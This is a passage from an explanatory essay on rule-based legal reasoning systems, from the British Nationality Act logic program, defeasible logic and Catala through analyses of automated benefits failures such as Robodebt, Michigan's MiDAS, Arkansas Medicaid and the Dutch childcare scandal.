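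The two control rules show why a finite set can be enough. Ownership chains can be of any length, but every step in them uses rule 2, and the companies whose holdings it adds up are either the owner itself or companies that the owner controls through an earlier use of rule 2. Two templates would therefore cover every case, one for a direct majority and one for a combined majority. For company C, they might produce this text:

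> A controls C because A and the companies it controls own more than half of C. A owns 30% of C and B owns 25%, which makes 55%. A controls B because A owns 60% of B.

As long as the patterns cover all possible proofs, the program can guarantee that no step is missing, because each template has a place for every fact that its pattern uses. A person can also check the wording of each template before anyone uses it. A language model can't guarantee completeness. In the *ProofTeller* experiments, models tended to pick the steps nearest the conclusion, and a model that did the same here might mention the 55% but leave out how A came to control B.

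Colombo and colleagues report that their explanations are comparable in quality to those written by language models, which can leave out critical information. They also stress that the Bank does not have to send confidential data to an outside service. An institution can also keep its data in-house by running an open model such as Llama 2 on its own computers, so the guarantee of completeness is the stronger reason to prefer templates where an omission could mislead a supervisor. Interest in language models has continued, and *VADAOrchestra* (2026) uses one to plan entire analyses in Vadalog.

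Complete explanations can be long. If a majority consists of 200 small holdings, the explanation has to list or summarise all of them, and the earlier experiments with circuit explanations suggest that long texts can overload readers. Comparing the quality of texts does not show whether analysts notice more errors. The guarantee also does not cover conclusions that the engine never reaches, such as control by the group with 55% of C if rules 25 and 26 miss it.

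Most of the evidence on Vadalog comes from its developers. Bellomarini is an author of the 2018 system paper, the concerted control and Kg4Vig papers, and the template paper. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a survey, gives a short outside description of what appears to be the template method but does not test it. Baldazzi and colleagues call the technical complexity of such systems a major barrier for analysts and decision-makers, who have to understand how features such as recursion and new objects interact. This complexity also makes outside testing harder.

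## Can a statute be written as rules?

The Bank of Italy's rule writers had to interpret one short provision before they could run it. A statute can contain hundreds of provisions that refer to each other. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known attempt to translate a statute into rules.

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. A group at Imperial College London that included Robert Kowalski chose to translate it into logic, partly because it was controversial and they hoped the translation would clarify the dispute. The Act also suited their method because most of its conditions concern plain matters, such as when and where someone was born, and no court had yet interpreted it when they began in the summer of 1983. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of its 73 pages in two months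 without expert legal help. The group estimated the whole program at about 500 rules.

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, at least one parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. In the notation of the benefits program, the rules look like this:

```
acquires(X, D, s1.1)     if  born_in_uk(X) and birth_date(X, D)
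                             and in_force(D)
                             and qualifying_parent(X, D)
qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Y, X) and citizen(Y, D)
qualifying_parent(X, D)  if  parent(Y, X) and settled(Y, D)
```

The researchers' first version of the program concluded only that X was a citizen. But section 1(3) lets some children register as citizens later if they did not become citizens under section 1(1) or 1(2), so the program also had to record the date X became a citizen and the section that applied. Later sections required further changes. Section 50 makes a man the father only of his legitimate children, while section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent can therefore change over time, so every rule that mentions a parent needs a date too.

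Sergot and colleagues defend this trial and error by arguing that a programmer can derive a program rigorously from a specification, but nobody can derive the specification as rigorously from a statute. A proof tree can show that Nora's payment follows from the office's rules, but there is no such proof that the rules follow from the law.

### A baby with unknown parents

Section 1(2) covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. The Act treats such a baby as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The part about parents becomes this condition:

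```
not ( X was not born to a qualifying parent )
```

The outer "not" is negation as failure, because the baby gets the benefit of the doubt. If the programmer uses negation as failure for the inner "not" too, the rule goes wrong when the parents are unknown. The engine cannot prove that either parent qualifies, so it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent. The whole condition is then false, so the program denies citizenship to the child the provision is meant to protect.

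Prolog could not express the inner "not", which needs positive evidence. The program replaces it with a statement that both parents are known and that neither was a citizen or settled at the time of the birth. Working out who was not a citizen would have meant negating most of the Act, so the user supplies that information instead.

This work also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents are found years later and neither qualified, the program withdraws its conclusion, because the contrary has now been shown, and the child turns out not to be a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this case and concluded that the drafters had probably not thought of it.

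Elsewhere the researchers had to fill gaps in the Act. It does not specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The date of birth fits the wording better, but it may be unknown, so the program uses the date the baby was found. Other provisions cover people who would have become citizens if they had not died. The researchers had to work out which conditions the drafters had in mind and write a second set of rules for people who had died, a task they describe as extremely tedious.

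Discretion was easier to encode. One clause lets the Secretary of State extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The program has an extra rule that applies if the Secretary of State has decided to extend the limit. Vague phrases such as "good character" also remain as conditions, so the program can answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. In both cases the program shows where a human decision is needed, but it cannot give the reasons for that decision.

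The group tested the program on a limited number of real and imaginary people. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by a research project on computational law, calls the program a proof of concept. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act saw a demonstration in January 1984 and noted that such a program could also help people draft legislation.

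### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, a legal scholar in Belfast, attacked the project in 1986 and restates his case in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He rejects the assumption that a statute has a core meaning that someone can find and write down. In his view, lawyers work out what a statute means by arguing against each other, and the meaning keeps shifting with the facts and the people involved, whereas rules fix one reading at one moment. He imagines two people going to court, each waving a printout stating that they should win.

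His evidence includes interviews that he and John Morison conducted with barristers. One barrister said that courts had defined every word of the licensing statute, and that the parties fought over every tiny point because money was at stake. Another said that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Barristers also valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules.

These interviews are good evidence about disputes, but barristers rarely see cases that nobody disputes. A benefits office may handle thousands of applications from people whose residence and income are clear. Prakken and Sartor (2015) report in *Law and Logic* that rule-based systems have greatly reduced two major causes of error in such work: officials not knowing all the regulations, and officials losing track of complicated conditions. Leith sees no successes and says that supposedly working systems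 usually turn out to be unused or little better than a checklist. But he is mainly concerned with programs meant to advise lawyers and magistrates, which had to compete with the user's own judgement, and an office that calculates payments in bulk has different needs.

Leith's objection still applies to the easy cases in one respect. Nora's residence may look clear only because someone decided, when writing the rules, that a registered address is enough. Morris (2020), in a University of Alberta law dissertation, answers that most criticisms of legal expert systems lose their force if people treat the encoding as one interpretation of the law instead of the correct one. This is sensible, but an office that accepts it can no longer tell Piet that the computer simply applied the statute. The office has to say whose interpretation the computer applied and defend that interpretation before the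 tribunal.

### Words without fixed boundaries

Leith blames the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart for encouraging the programmers, because Hart thought that most law was settled, with a "penumbra of doubt" around it. But Hart's account of that penumbra also explains much of the programmers' difficulty. He called legal language open-textured, meaning that words such as "reasonable" have clear cases but no fixed boundary that settles every new case in advance.

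Bench-Capon, in *Open Texture and Argumentation*, gives the example of a heating payment for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". If a clerk using a program with this condition enters that 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat, the program grants the payment. All the inferences are correct, but the clerk has made the only difficult decision. The applicant would want to know why the clerk decided this, but the explanation, like MYCIN's "You said so", goes back only as far as the clerk's answer.

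In an earlier paper on this problem, Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot proposed that the program should derive arguments on both sides and leave the choice to a person with the authority to make it. For Acacia Avenue, it might derive one argument from the single glazing and another from the new boiler. Bench-Capon and Sergot rejected replacing "hard to heat" with a sharp test, such as a heating bill above a certain amount, because this imposes an interpretation that a court might not share. They also rejected degrees of truth, such as "0.7 hard to heat", because nobody could sensibly choose the numbers.

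Later researchers tried to model the choice as well. Bench-Capon describes how they did this for Pierson v Post, an American case about a man who killed a fox that another man was hunting. The majority held that a hunter does not own a wild animal until he has seized it, because any looser test would make the law unclear. A dissenting judge wanted to encourage fox hunting, which he considered useful. A program can represent both arguments and record that the court put clarity above usefulness. It can then apply that preference to later cases, but the preference comes from the court.

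In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue that explanations structured as arguments suit the law best because people can contest them. They list testing in real courts as an open problem, so their claim rests mainly on how well such explanations match legal reasoning.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another. Section 11 of the Nationality Act makes certain people citizens, but a subsection excludes some of them unless a further condition holds. Sergot and colleagues wrote a separate rule for the excluded group and added "not prevented by section 11(2)" to the main rule. The benefits program handles exclusions the same way.

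Defeasible logic keeps the provisions separate and states which of them is stronger. A defeasible rule is one whose conclusion a stronger rule can override. Suppose that the benefits office adds a provision under which a fraud penalty stops counting after five years:

```
r1   entitled(X)      if  resident(X) and low_income(X)
r2   not entitled(X)  if  fraud_penalty(X)
r3   entitled(X)      if  resident(X) and low_income(X)
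                          and fraud_penalty(X) and expired_penalty(X)

r2 is stronger than r1
r3 is stronger than r2
```

A conclusion survives if at least one rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it loses to a stronger applicable rule on the conclusion's side. Suppose Piet really does have a penalty, and it is six years old. All three rules apply. The only rule against his entitlement is r2, and it loses to r3, so the conclusion that he is entitled survives. The opposite conclusion fails, because r2 cannot beat r3. The result changes as his file grows:

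| Piet's file | Rules that apply | Surviving conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with a low income | r1 | Entitled |
| The same, with a recent penalty | r1, r2 | Not entitled |
| The same, with an expired penalty | r1, r2, r3 | Entitled |

If the rule writer forgets to state that r3 is stronger than r2, neither conclusion follows in the last case. This is inconvenient, but it does show that the rules do not settle that case.

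A more dangerous mistake is to leave the first two conditions out of r3 on the grounds that r1 already contains them. Then r3 on its own would entitle anyone with an expired penalty. A rich applicant living abroad would get the payment if he had an expired penalty for fraud, but not otherwise. Prakken and Sartor avoid this with an alternative in which the exception names the rule it switches off. The expiry provision would then disable only r2, and Piet would still have to meet the conditions in r1 to be entitled.

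The statute may not specify which provision is stronger. Bench-Capon lists three principles that lawyers use: the more specific law prevails over the more general one, the later over the earlier, and the law from a higher authority over one from a lower authority. A program can easily apply each principle, but the principles can conflict. A local by-law may be later and more specific than an act of parliament, which has higher authority, and someone then has to argue which principle comes first.

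Some exceptions are not written in any text. Prakken and Sartor recall the famous case of a grandson who killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance. He met every condition of the inheritance law, but the court refused him on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. An office that relied only on its rule base would have paid him. Prakken and Sartor consider such cases rare, partly because statutes already contain broad exceptions such as self-defence.

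LegalRuleML, the RuleML offshoot for legal norms, gives people a standard way to record these features. A rule writer can mark a rule as strict or defeasible and add a statement that one rule overrides another. For the benefits program, the first priority would look roughly like this:

```
<lrml:Override over="#r2" under="#r1"/>
```

Each rule can have a link to the passage of law behind it, along with details such as its author, its jurisdiction and the period in which it applies. LegalRuleML can also store several translations of the same passage into rules and label them as alternatives. The Bank of Italy's rule writers could have used this to keep both readings of "considered jointly". An auditor could then see that there had been a choice, which isn't visible in a single set of rules, though the markup would not determine which reading is right.

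### Who has to prove the exception?

A court often has to decide a case when it cannot establish all the facts. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. PROLEG, a system that Ken Satoh and colleagues developed in Japan, builds the burden of proof into its rules. It follows a theory that Japanese judges learn for civil cases, which divides the conditions of a claim between the two sides.

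Prakken and Sartor use a simple contract as an example of an exception. An offer and an acceptance create a binding contract, unless the person who accepted was insane at the time. In PROLEG, this becomes a general rule and a separate exception:

```
binding_contract  <=  offer, acceptance
exception(binding_contract, insanity)
```

The party relying on the contract has to prove the offer and the acceptance, while the party trying to escape it has to prove the insanity. If the doctors disagree and the judge remains unsure, the exception fails and the contract stands. If the rule writer had made sanity a third condition of the general rule, the contract would have failed on the same evidence.

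In the benefits program, the wording of the rules happened to determine whether a missing record hurt Nora or the office. In PROLEG, the rule writer places each fact on the side that bears the burden of proving it under the law. Which side bears that burden is a legal question that negation as failure does not settle. Prakken and Sartor point out that if a benefit has different rates for married and unmarried people, the law may require proof of either status. A program that treats everyone without a marriage certificate as unmarried would then apply the wrong law.

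### Precedents as rules

Courts gradually fill in open-textured terms, and a program can use their decisions too. The usual method represents a precedent as two opposed rules and a priority. Suppose a tribunal has decided that a house with high ceilings and single glazing was hard to heat, even though it was small and had a new boiler:

```
p1   hard_to_heat(H)      if  high_ceilings(H) and single_glazing(H)
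p2   not hard_to_heat(H)  if  small(H) and new_boiler(H)

p1 is stronger than p2
```

The first rule lists the reasons for the decision, the second lists the reasons against it, and the priority records which set outweighed the other. The method gives a clear answer in some later cases. If the next house has the same features but an old boiler, the reasons for the payment are even stronger, so the precedent requires the same result.

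Most new cases match the precedent less closely. Suppose another house has high ceilings but double glazing, a new boiler and a sheltered position. One of the original reasons for the payment is missing, and there is a new reason against it. According to John Horty's analysis, which Prakken and Sartor explain, either decision is consistent with the precedent. The tribunal may follow the precedent and grant the payment, or distinguish it and refuse.

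The tribunal's decision then binds later tribunals, so even following a precedent can change the law. If the tribunal follows the precedent here, it establishes that high ceilings outweigh a new boiler and a sheltered position. The original precedent alone would have allowed a later tribunal to refuse the payment for an identical house, but that tribunal would now have to overrule the new decision to do so.

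Prakken and Sartor illustrate distinguishing with an American case from 1974. Olga Monge lost her job after she refused to go out with her foreman. Earlier decisions allowed an employer to dismiss someone in her position for any reason or none. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire added an exception for dismissals motivated by bad faith, malice or retaliation. A program could have shown that this exception was consistent with the earlier cases, but not that the court ought to make it.

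The method also applies only after somebody has decided that the ceilings count as high. Prakken and Sartor acknowledge that such models capture only the step from intermediate descriptions like this one to the legal term. A tribunal can use such a program to find which outcomes past decisions permit, provided that everyone accepts how the houses have been described.

### Statute and code on the same page

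Laws on taxes and family benefits contain fewer terms like "hard to heat" and more arithmetic. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for this kind of law. The programmer copies the statute into a file and writes a short piece of code below each article. A lawyer can sit next to the programmer and check each article against its code, without searching through a separate program.

Catala is based on prioritised default logic, in which a general definition applies unless an exception does. Simplified, a file for an invented family payment might look like this:

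```
Article 4. The payment is 200 a month.
    payment = 200

Article 5. For a household with three or more children, it is 260.
    exception to article 4:  payment = 260  if  children >= 3

Article 6. For a household with a disabled member, it is 300.
    exception to article 4:  payment = 300  if  disabled_member
```

A family with four children and a disabled member meets the conditions of both exceptions. The text leaves unclear whether the legislature wanted to pay the higher amount, 300, or to add the two supplements together, which would make 360. An ordinary program would probably pay the amount for whichever exception the programmer happened to test first. A Catala program reports a conflict and stops, so the lawyer and the programmer have to settle the question and write down the answer.

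Catala's designers also proved, using a proof checker, that their method of translating Catala into a simpler general-purpose language preserves its meaning. This removes one source of error between the reviewed text and the result. It does not catch the error if the lawyer and the programmer both misread article 5, a limit that Sergot and colleagues described in 1986.

Catala's designers tested the language on sections of the US tax code and on French family benefits, and ran user studies. Their work on family benefits uncovered a bug in the official French software. Researchers have since encoded French housing benefits in Catala, and the French tax administration has worked on a Catala version of its income tax calculation. These are more demanding tests than the examples in the 2021 paper. However, an encoding remains a demonstration until an agency uses it to issue bills or payments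 and is accountable for any errors.

### Would two teams write the same rules?

Catala starts from an existing statute. Supporters of "Rules as Code" want governments to write the code while they draft the law, so that they find ambiguities while the legislature can still remove them. In 2018, a team from several New Zealand government agencies tried this approach on existing laws about property tax rebates and holiday pay.

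In the 1950s the American legal theorist Layman Allen proposed that drafters make the logical structure of their sentences explicit. Prakken and Sartor illustrate the ambiguity this would remove with a job advertisement for "persons having a degree in economics and in law", which could mean people with both degrees or people with either one. Under Allen's method, the drafter would have to write AND or OR and say whether anyone else can apply. Drafters have made little use of the method for official texts, partly because the results tend to be longer and clumsier. It was more successful for analysing existing documents.

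If a statute could be translated into rules in only one way, competent people working separately should produce rules that give the same results. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a law that looks easy to automate, the speed limit. They recorded a car's speed during a commute of about an hour and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that issued tickets. The speed and the limit were both known numbers, yet some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every second the car was over the limit.

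The speed limit was clear to all the programmers, but they had to decide how far over it a driver must be to commit an offence, whether a few seconds count, and when one offence ends and the next begins. The law leaves these decisions to police officers, who make them without noticing. One group of programmers received a specification that lawyers had reviewed, and their results still differed, though less than the others' did.

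These programmers had no legal training, but legally trained participants also disagreed when Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues asked them to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Their rules became considerably more alike after the researchers checked them, by hand and by computer, for correct use of the coding language and its conventions. Much of the initial disagreement was therefore about how to write rules, for example what to name a condition. The rest came from the statute's ambiguous sentences and references to other provisions. The researchers concluded that the code needed a legal evaluation as well as these technical checks.

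Both experiments are small and use short texts, and neither measures how often independent encodings of a benefits statute would disagree about real applicants. An agency could measure this by having two teams encode its policy separately and running both programs on the same old files. When the programs disagree, the agency can trace the difference to a particular rule and ask a lawyer which reading the agency is prepared to defend. This test may miss errors that both teams made.

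## Can a decision follow explicit rules and still be unaccountable?

An agency can ask its lawyers which reading of a statute is defensible and then ignore their answer. In 2014, Australian government lawyers warned that a proposed method of finding overpaid benefits might not comply with social security law. The Department of Human Services still used the method from July 2015 to November 2019, in the scheme now known as Robodebt. The scheme involved no machine learning, and its arithmetic was simple enough to do by hand.

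### A debt from an average

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department used the tax office's annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided the year's income evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, it asked the person to explain the difference and demanded repayment if they could not.

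Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 26,000 dollars in total, then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she claims a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above 200. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in that period. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, giving her an income of 1,000 dollars in each. At that income, she would have been entitled to only 600 − (0.5 × 800) = 200 dollars a fortnight. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for 5,200 dollars that she doesn't owe.

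The average understates her income for the months when she worked, but this doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefit then. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady incomes. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, government data showed that only around 5% of people on Newstart, then the main unemployment payment, and less than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year.

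In the notation of the benefits program, the scheme amounts to two rules:

```
assumed_income(X, F, A/26)  if  annual_income(X, A) and fortnight(F)
overpaid(X, F)              if  assumed_income(X, F, E)
                                and reported_income(X, F, R)
                                and E > R and not explained(X, F)
```

A rule engine could produce a valid proof tree for the woman's debt. The leaves would be her tax record and her own reports, all of them true. The error is in the first rule, which treats an average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight.

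The condition "not explained" is negation as failure, and it put the burden of proof on the recipient. The department looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so people had to find payslips several years old, and a lost payslip counted against them. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the department had the power to obtain such records itself.

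Officials seldom used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the average was reliable, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The older practice therefore required the person's income to be regular, a condition the automated version left out.

### Who knew that it was unlawful?

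The idea came from a compliance team at Human Services. In June 2014, the team claimed in a memo that the law allowed averaging, citing a provision that permits it only in specific circumstances. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, objected in October. One of its lawyers advised that debts from such "smoothing" might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services also compared the averaged debts with amounts its staff had calculated by hand in 2014, and found that just over 95% differed.

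When Social Services repeated its objections in January 2015, a manager at Human Services removed the references to averaging from a draft briefing for the minister. The final briefing mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. The minister signed it in February. In March, officials assured Cabinet in writing that the proposal would not change how the government assessed income or calculated overpayments. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal.

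By the end of 2016, critics outside the government had noticed the inaccurate debts and were suggesting that averaging was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the legislation. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled him by telling his office that the design had changed since the 2014 legal advice, and by withholding the lawyer's instructions, which would have shown that it had not.

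The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears individual appeals, rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in many cases, but Human Services kept using it. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law.

Robodebt affected a large number of people. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judge gives these figures:

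| | Amount (Australian dollars) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully asserted | at least 1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
| Money recovered | about 751 million | about 381,000 |

Some of these people did owe money, since the settlement has a category for those whose recalculated debt was at least as large as what the government had recovered. The judge also refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt.

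The government cancelled or refunded the debts and paid about 112 million dollars to settle a class action in 2021. The Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, then made thousands of internal documents public. Lawyers for the recipients used them to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was lawful. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to 548.5 million dollars, with 475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). They can choose a fixed payment of 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, or an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action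 settlement*).

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in 2026 that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four. It did not refer the two to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial.

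### Fraud by silence in Michigan

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for deciding claims and detecting fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the system found a discrepancy, for example between a claimant's reported income and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system automatically issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended.

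Fraud requires intent, which neither a discrepancy nor an unanswered questionnaire establishes. An employer may have made a mistake, or the claimant may never have seen the questions. Internal legal advice on Robodebt seems to have relied on a similar unsupported assumption, that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of them, it found that 93% of the findings were wrong. That rate covers only findings made by the computer system, not every case. In a later review of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed about 47.5% of those it had examined by May 2017, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

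The state's Auditor General criticised the notices in 2016, finding that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Some innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. By then, the agency had said that employees would double-check the system's findings. In August 2017 it announced refunds of more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. The state has also awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan says was designed to operate without human oversight.

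### A coding error in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to make this decision. Nurses still asked each person questions, but the algorithm used the answers to sort people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

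*What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed. The program cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32. The people who sued the state alleged an average cut of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), in which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour.

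The lawsuit exposed two mistakes in the software. As Lecher reports, the company that installed it had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems with diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. The same answers always produced the same hours, so running the program again would have reproduced the mistakes. The lawyers found the mistakes by questioning the people who knew the algorithm and comparing it with what the software did.

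In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm on the procedural ground that it had not given the public adequate notice. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, and the department continued to use the formula. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state's Supreme Court overturned his decision by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Giving the public notice of the formula did not by itself restore anyone's hours.

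The department had reason to prefer a formula because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid expected it to use an objective tool. A federal official later wrote that nurses could not use discretion to allocate hours. Two nurses may well give the same person different amounts of care, and a recipient can hardly check whether a nurse's judgement was consistent. A formula can be checked for consistency, but only by someone who can see it.

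### Strict rules and a learned model in the Netherlands

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a learned model as well as rules. The tax authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. From 2013 they used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials examined the files with high scores. Parents also came under suspicion in other ways, such as through investigations of childcare agencies. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the scandal as a case of discrimination by an unregulated algorithm.

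Nationality was one of the model's risk factors. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged this use unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The tax authorities had stopped using the model in July 2020. Low-income households were also overrepresented. Households with incomes under 20,000 euros had 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

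The model influenced whom the officials checked, but a rule determined what happened next. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs and prove that they had. If a family had received 9,000 euros and could not prove the last 100 euros of its own contribution, the authorities could demand the whole 9,000 back. This rule was easy to understand and to trace.

Many parents appealed, but the highest administrative court, the Raad van State, upheld the demands for years. In Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), the head of the data protection authority calls its rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation and allowed the authorities to reduce the benefit in proportion to the missing amount. Parliament had not changed the statute, so the court could presumably have adopted the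 milder reading earlier.

Parents would still have had to repay everything, even though an explainable model could have shown them why officials had picked their files. A milder repayment rule would have spared many families from ruin, but the model would still have directed officials disproportionately to people of certain nationalities. In 2024, a parliamentary inquiry blamed institutions more broadly. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) quotes the inquiry's report as describing those in power as "blind to people, blind to justice".

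### What failed in each case

All four cases combined several failures:

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Arkansas | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | An average counts as actual income | Silence counts as fraud | Two health conditions coded wrongly | Small gaps lead to full repayment |
| Data | Annual totals for a fortnightly test | Discrepancies in wage records | No major failure known | Nationality as a risk factor |
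| Notice | People had to explain old discrepancies | Unclear accusations, often unseen | Too little public notice | Parents not told why they were selected |
| Appeal | Tribunal rulings did not change the method | Many learned of the finding too late | Errors emerged only in a lawsuit | Highest court upheld demands until 2019 |
| Institution | Officials concealed legal problems | No routine human check at first | Formula kept under an emergency rule | Officials and courts accepted harsh results |

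The row for rules shows different kinds of mistake. In Arkansas, the code did not match the intended algorithm, and a programmer could correct it. In Australia, the code did what its designers intended, but what they intended was unlawful. The Dutch repayment rule was harsh, but the highest court considered it correct at the time.

### Would published rules and proofs have helped?

Supporters of declarative rules can fairly object that these cases do not test their approach, because Robodebt, MiDAS and the Arkansas algorithm were conventional programs. Their owners did not publish the rules in a form outsiders could run, link each rule to a section of law, or give people a proof of the result in their case. A fair test is to ask what would have changed if they had.

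Publishing Robodebt's rules could have made a difference at the start. Officials assured Cabinet that the way the government assessed income would not change, and a published rule that divided annual income by 26 would have contradicted them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends making business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. But critics worked out that the scheme averaged income by the end of 2016 without seeing the code, and the department kept using the method for almost three more years.

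Proof trees would have helped individuals more. The woman in the example would have seen that the department had assigned her 1,000 dollars for a fortnight when she had no job. She would have known which payslips or bank statements to look for, though she would still have had to find them. A proof from MiDAS would have shown that the only ground for a fraud finding was an unanswered questionnaire. That would have been a strong argument on appeal, but no help to someone who did not know about the accusation.

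The mistakes in the rules are the easiest to catch with formal checks. A lawyer could require that nobody who reports every fortnight's income correctly gets a debt. A program that searches for counterexamples would soon find a person who works for half the year. For MiDAS, the requirement could be that every fraud finding rest on at least one fact about intent, and the rule that inferred fraud from silence would fail. In Arkansas, a second team could have encoded the intended algorithm independently and run both programs on the same files. The results would have differed for some people with cerebral palsy or diabetes, which would have exposed the errors without a lawsuit.

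However, someone has to act on the results. Human Services already knew in 2014 that more than 95% of its averaged debts differed from the manual calculations, so a counterexample would have added little. A formal check would not have flagged the Dutch repayment rule either, because a program that demanded the full 9,000 euros would have matched the law as the highest court then interpreted it. The check could have shown how much a family might lose because of 100 euros, but officials and judges could already see that in their files.

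Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations come under the heading of automated decision-making. Others would require officials to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, oblige departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations, and make the tribunal's first-instance decisions public if they have implications for social security policy. Publishing those decisions could have helped recipients a great deal, because the tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging, and a person with a new demand could have cited those decisions in her own appeal.

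## Must a model be opaque to be accurate?

The Australian debt rule was unlawful, but critics could at least work out what it was and attack it. For many tasks, nobody has a rule to publish. The benefits office cannot look up in a statute which files are most likely to contain a mistake, and experienced caseworkers may only be able to say that some files look odd. The usual solution is a learned model, and many people assume that the most accurate learned models are too complicated to read. If they are right, an agency has to choose between accurate decisions and decisions it can explain. Whether it faces this choice depends largely on the kind of data it has.

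### Why learning displaced hand-written rules

The developers of an expert system like MYCIN had to find specialists with time to spare, get them to describe how they reached decisions, turn the answers into rules, and correct the rules when test cases came out wrong. This was slow, partly because experts often can't explain how they do what they do. Early medical systems were hard to extend because they depended on hand-written knowledge, according to *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Even a short scoring system can take a long time to build by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions a collaborator who spent months trying to build one by adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers.

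The rules then need maintenance. For example, doctors assessed sepsis with a set of criteria called SIRS until an expert consensus replaced them with SOFA, a score for organ failure. Someone has to find every rule that mentions SIRS, choose new thresholds, and check the other rules that depend on the ones changed. With a learned model, the hospital can refit the model on new cases, although collecting enough of them may take a while.

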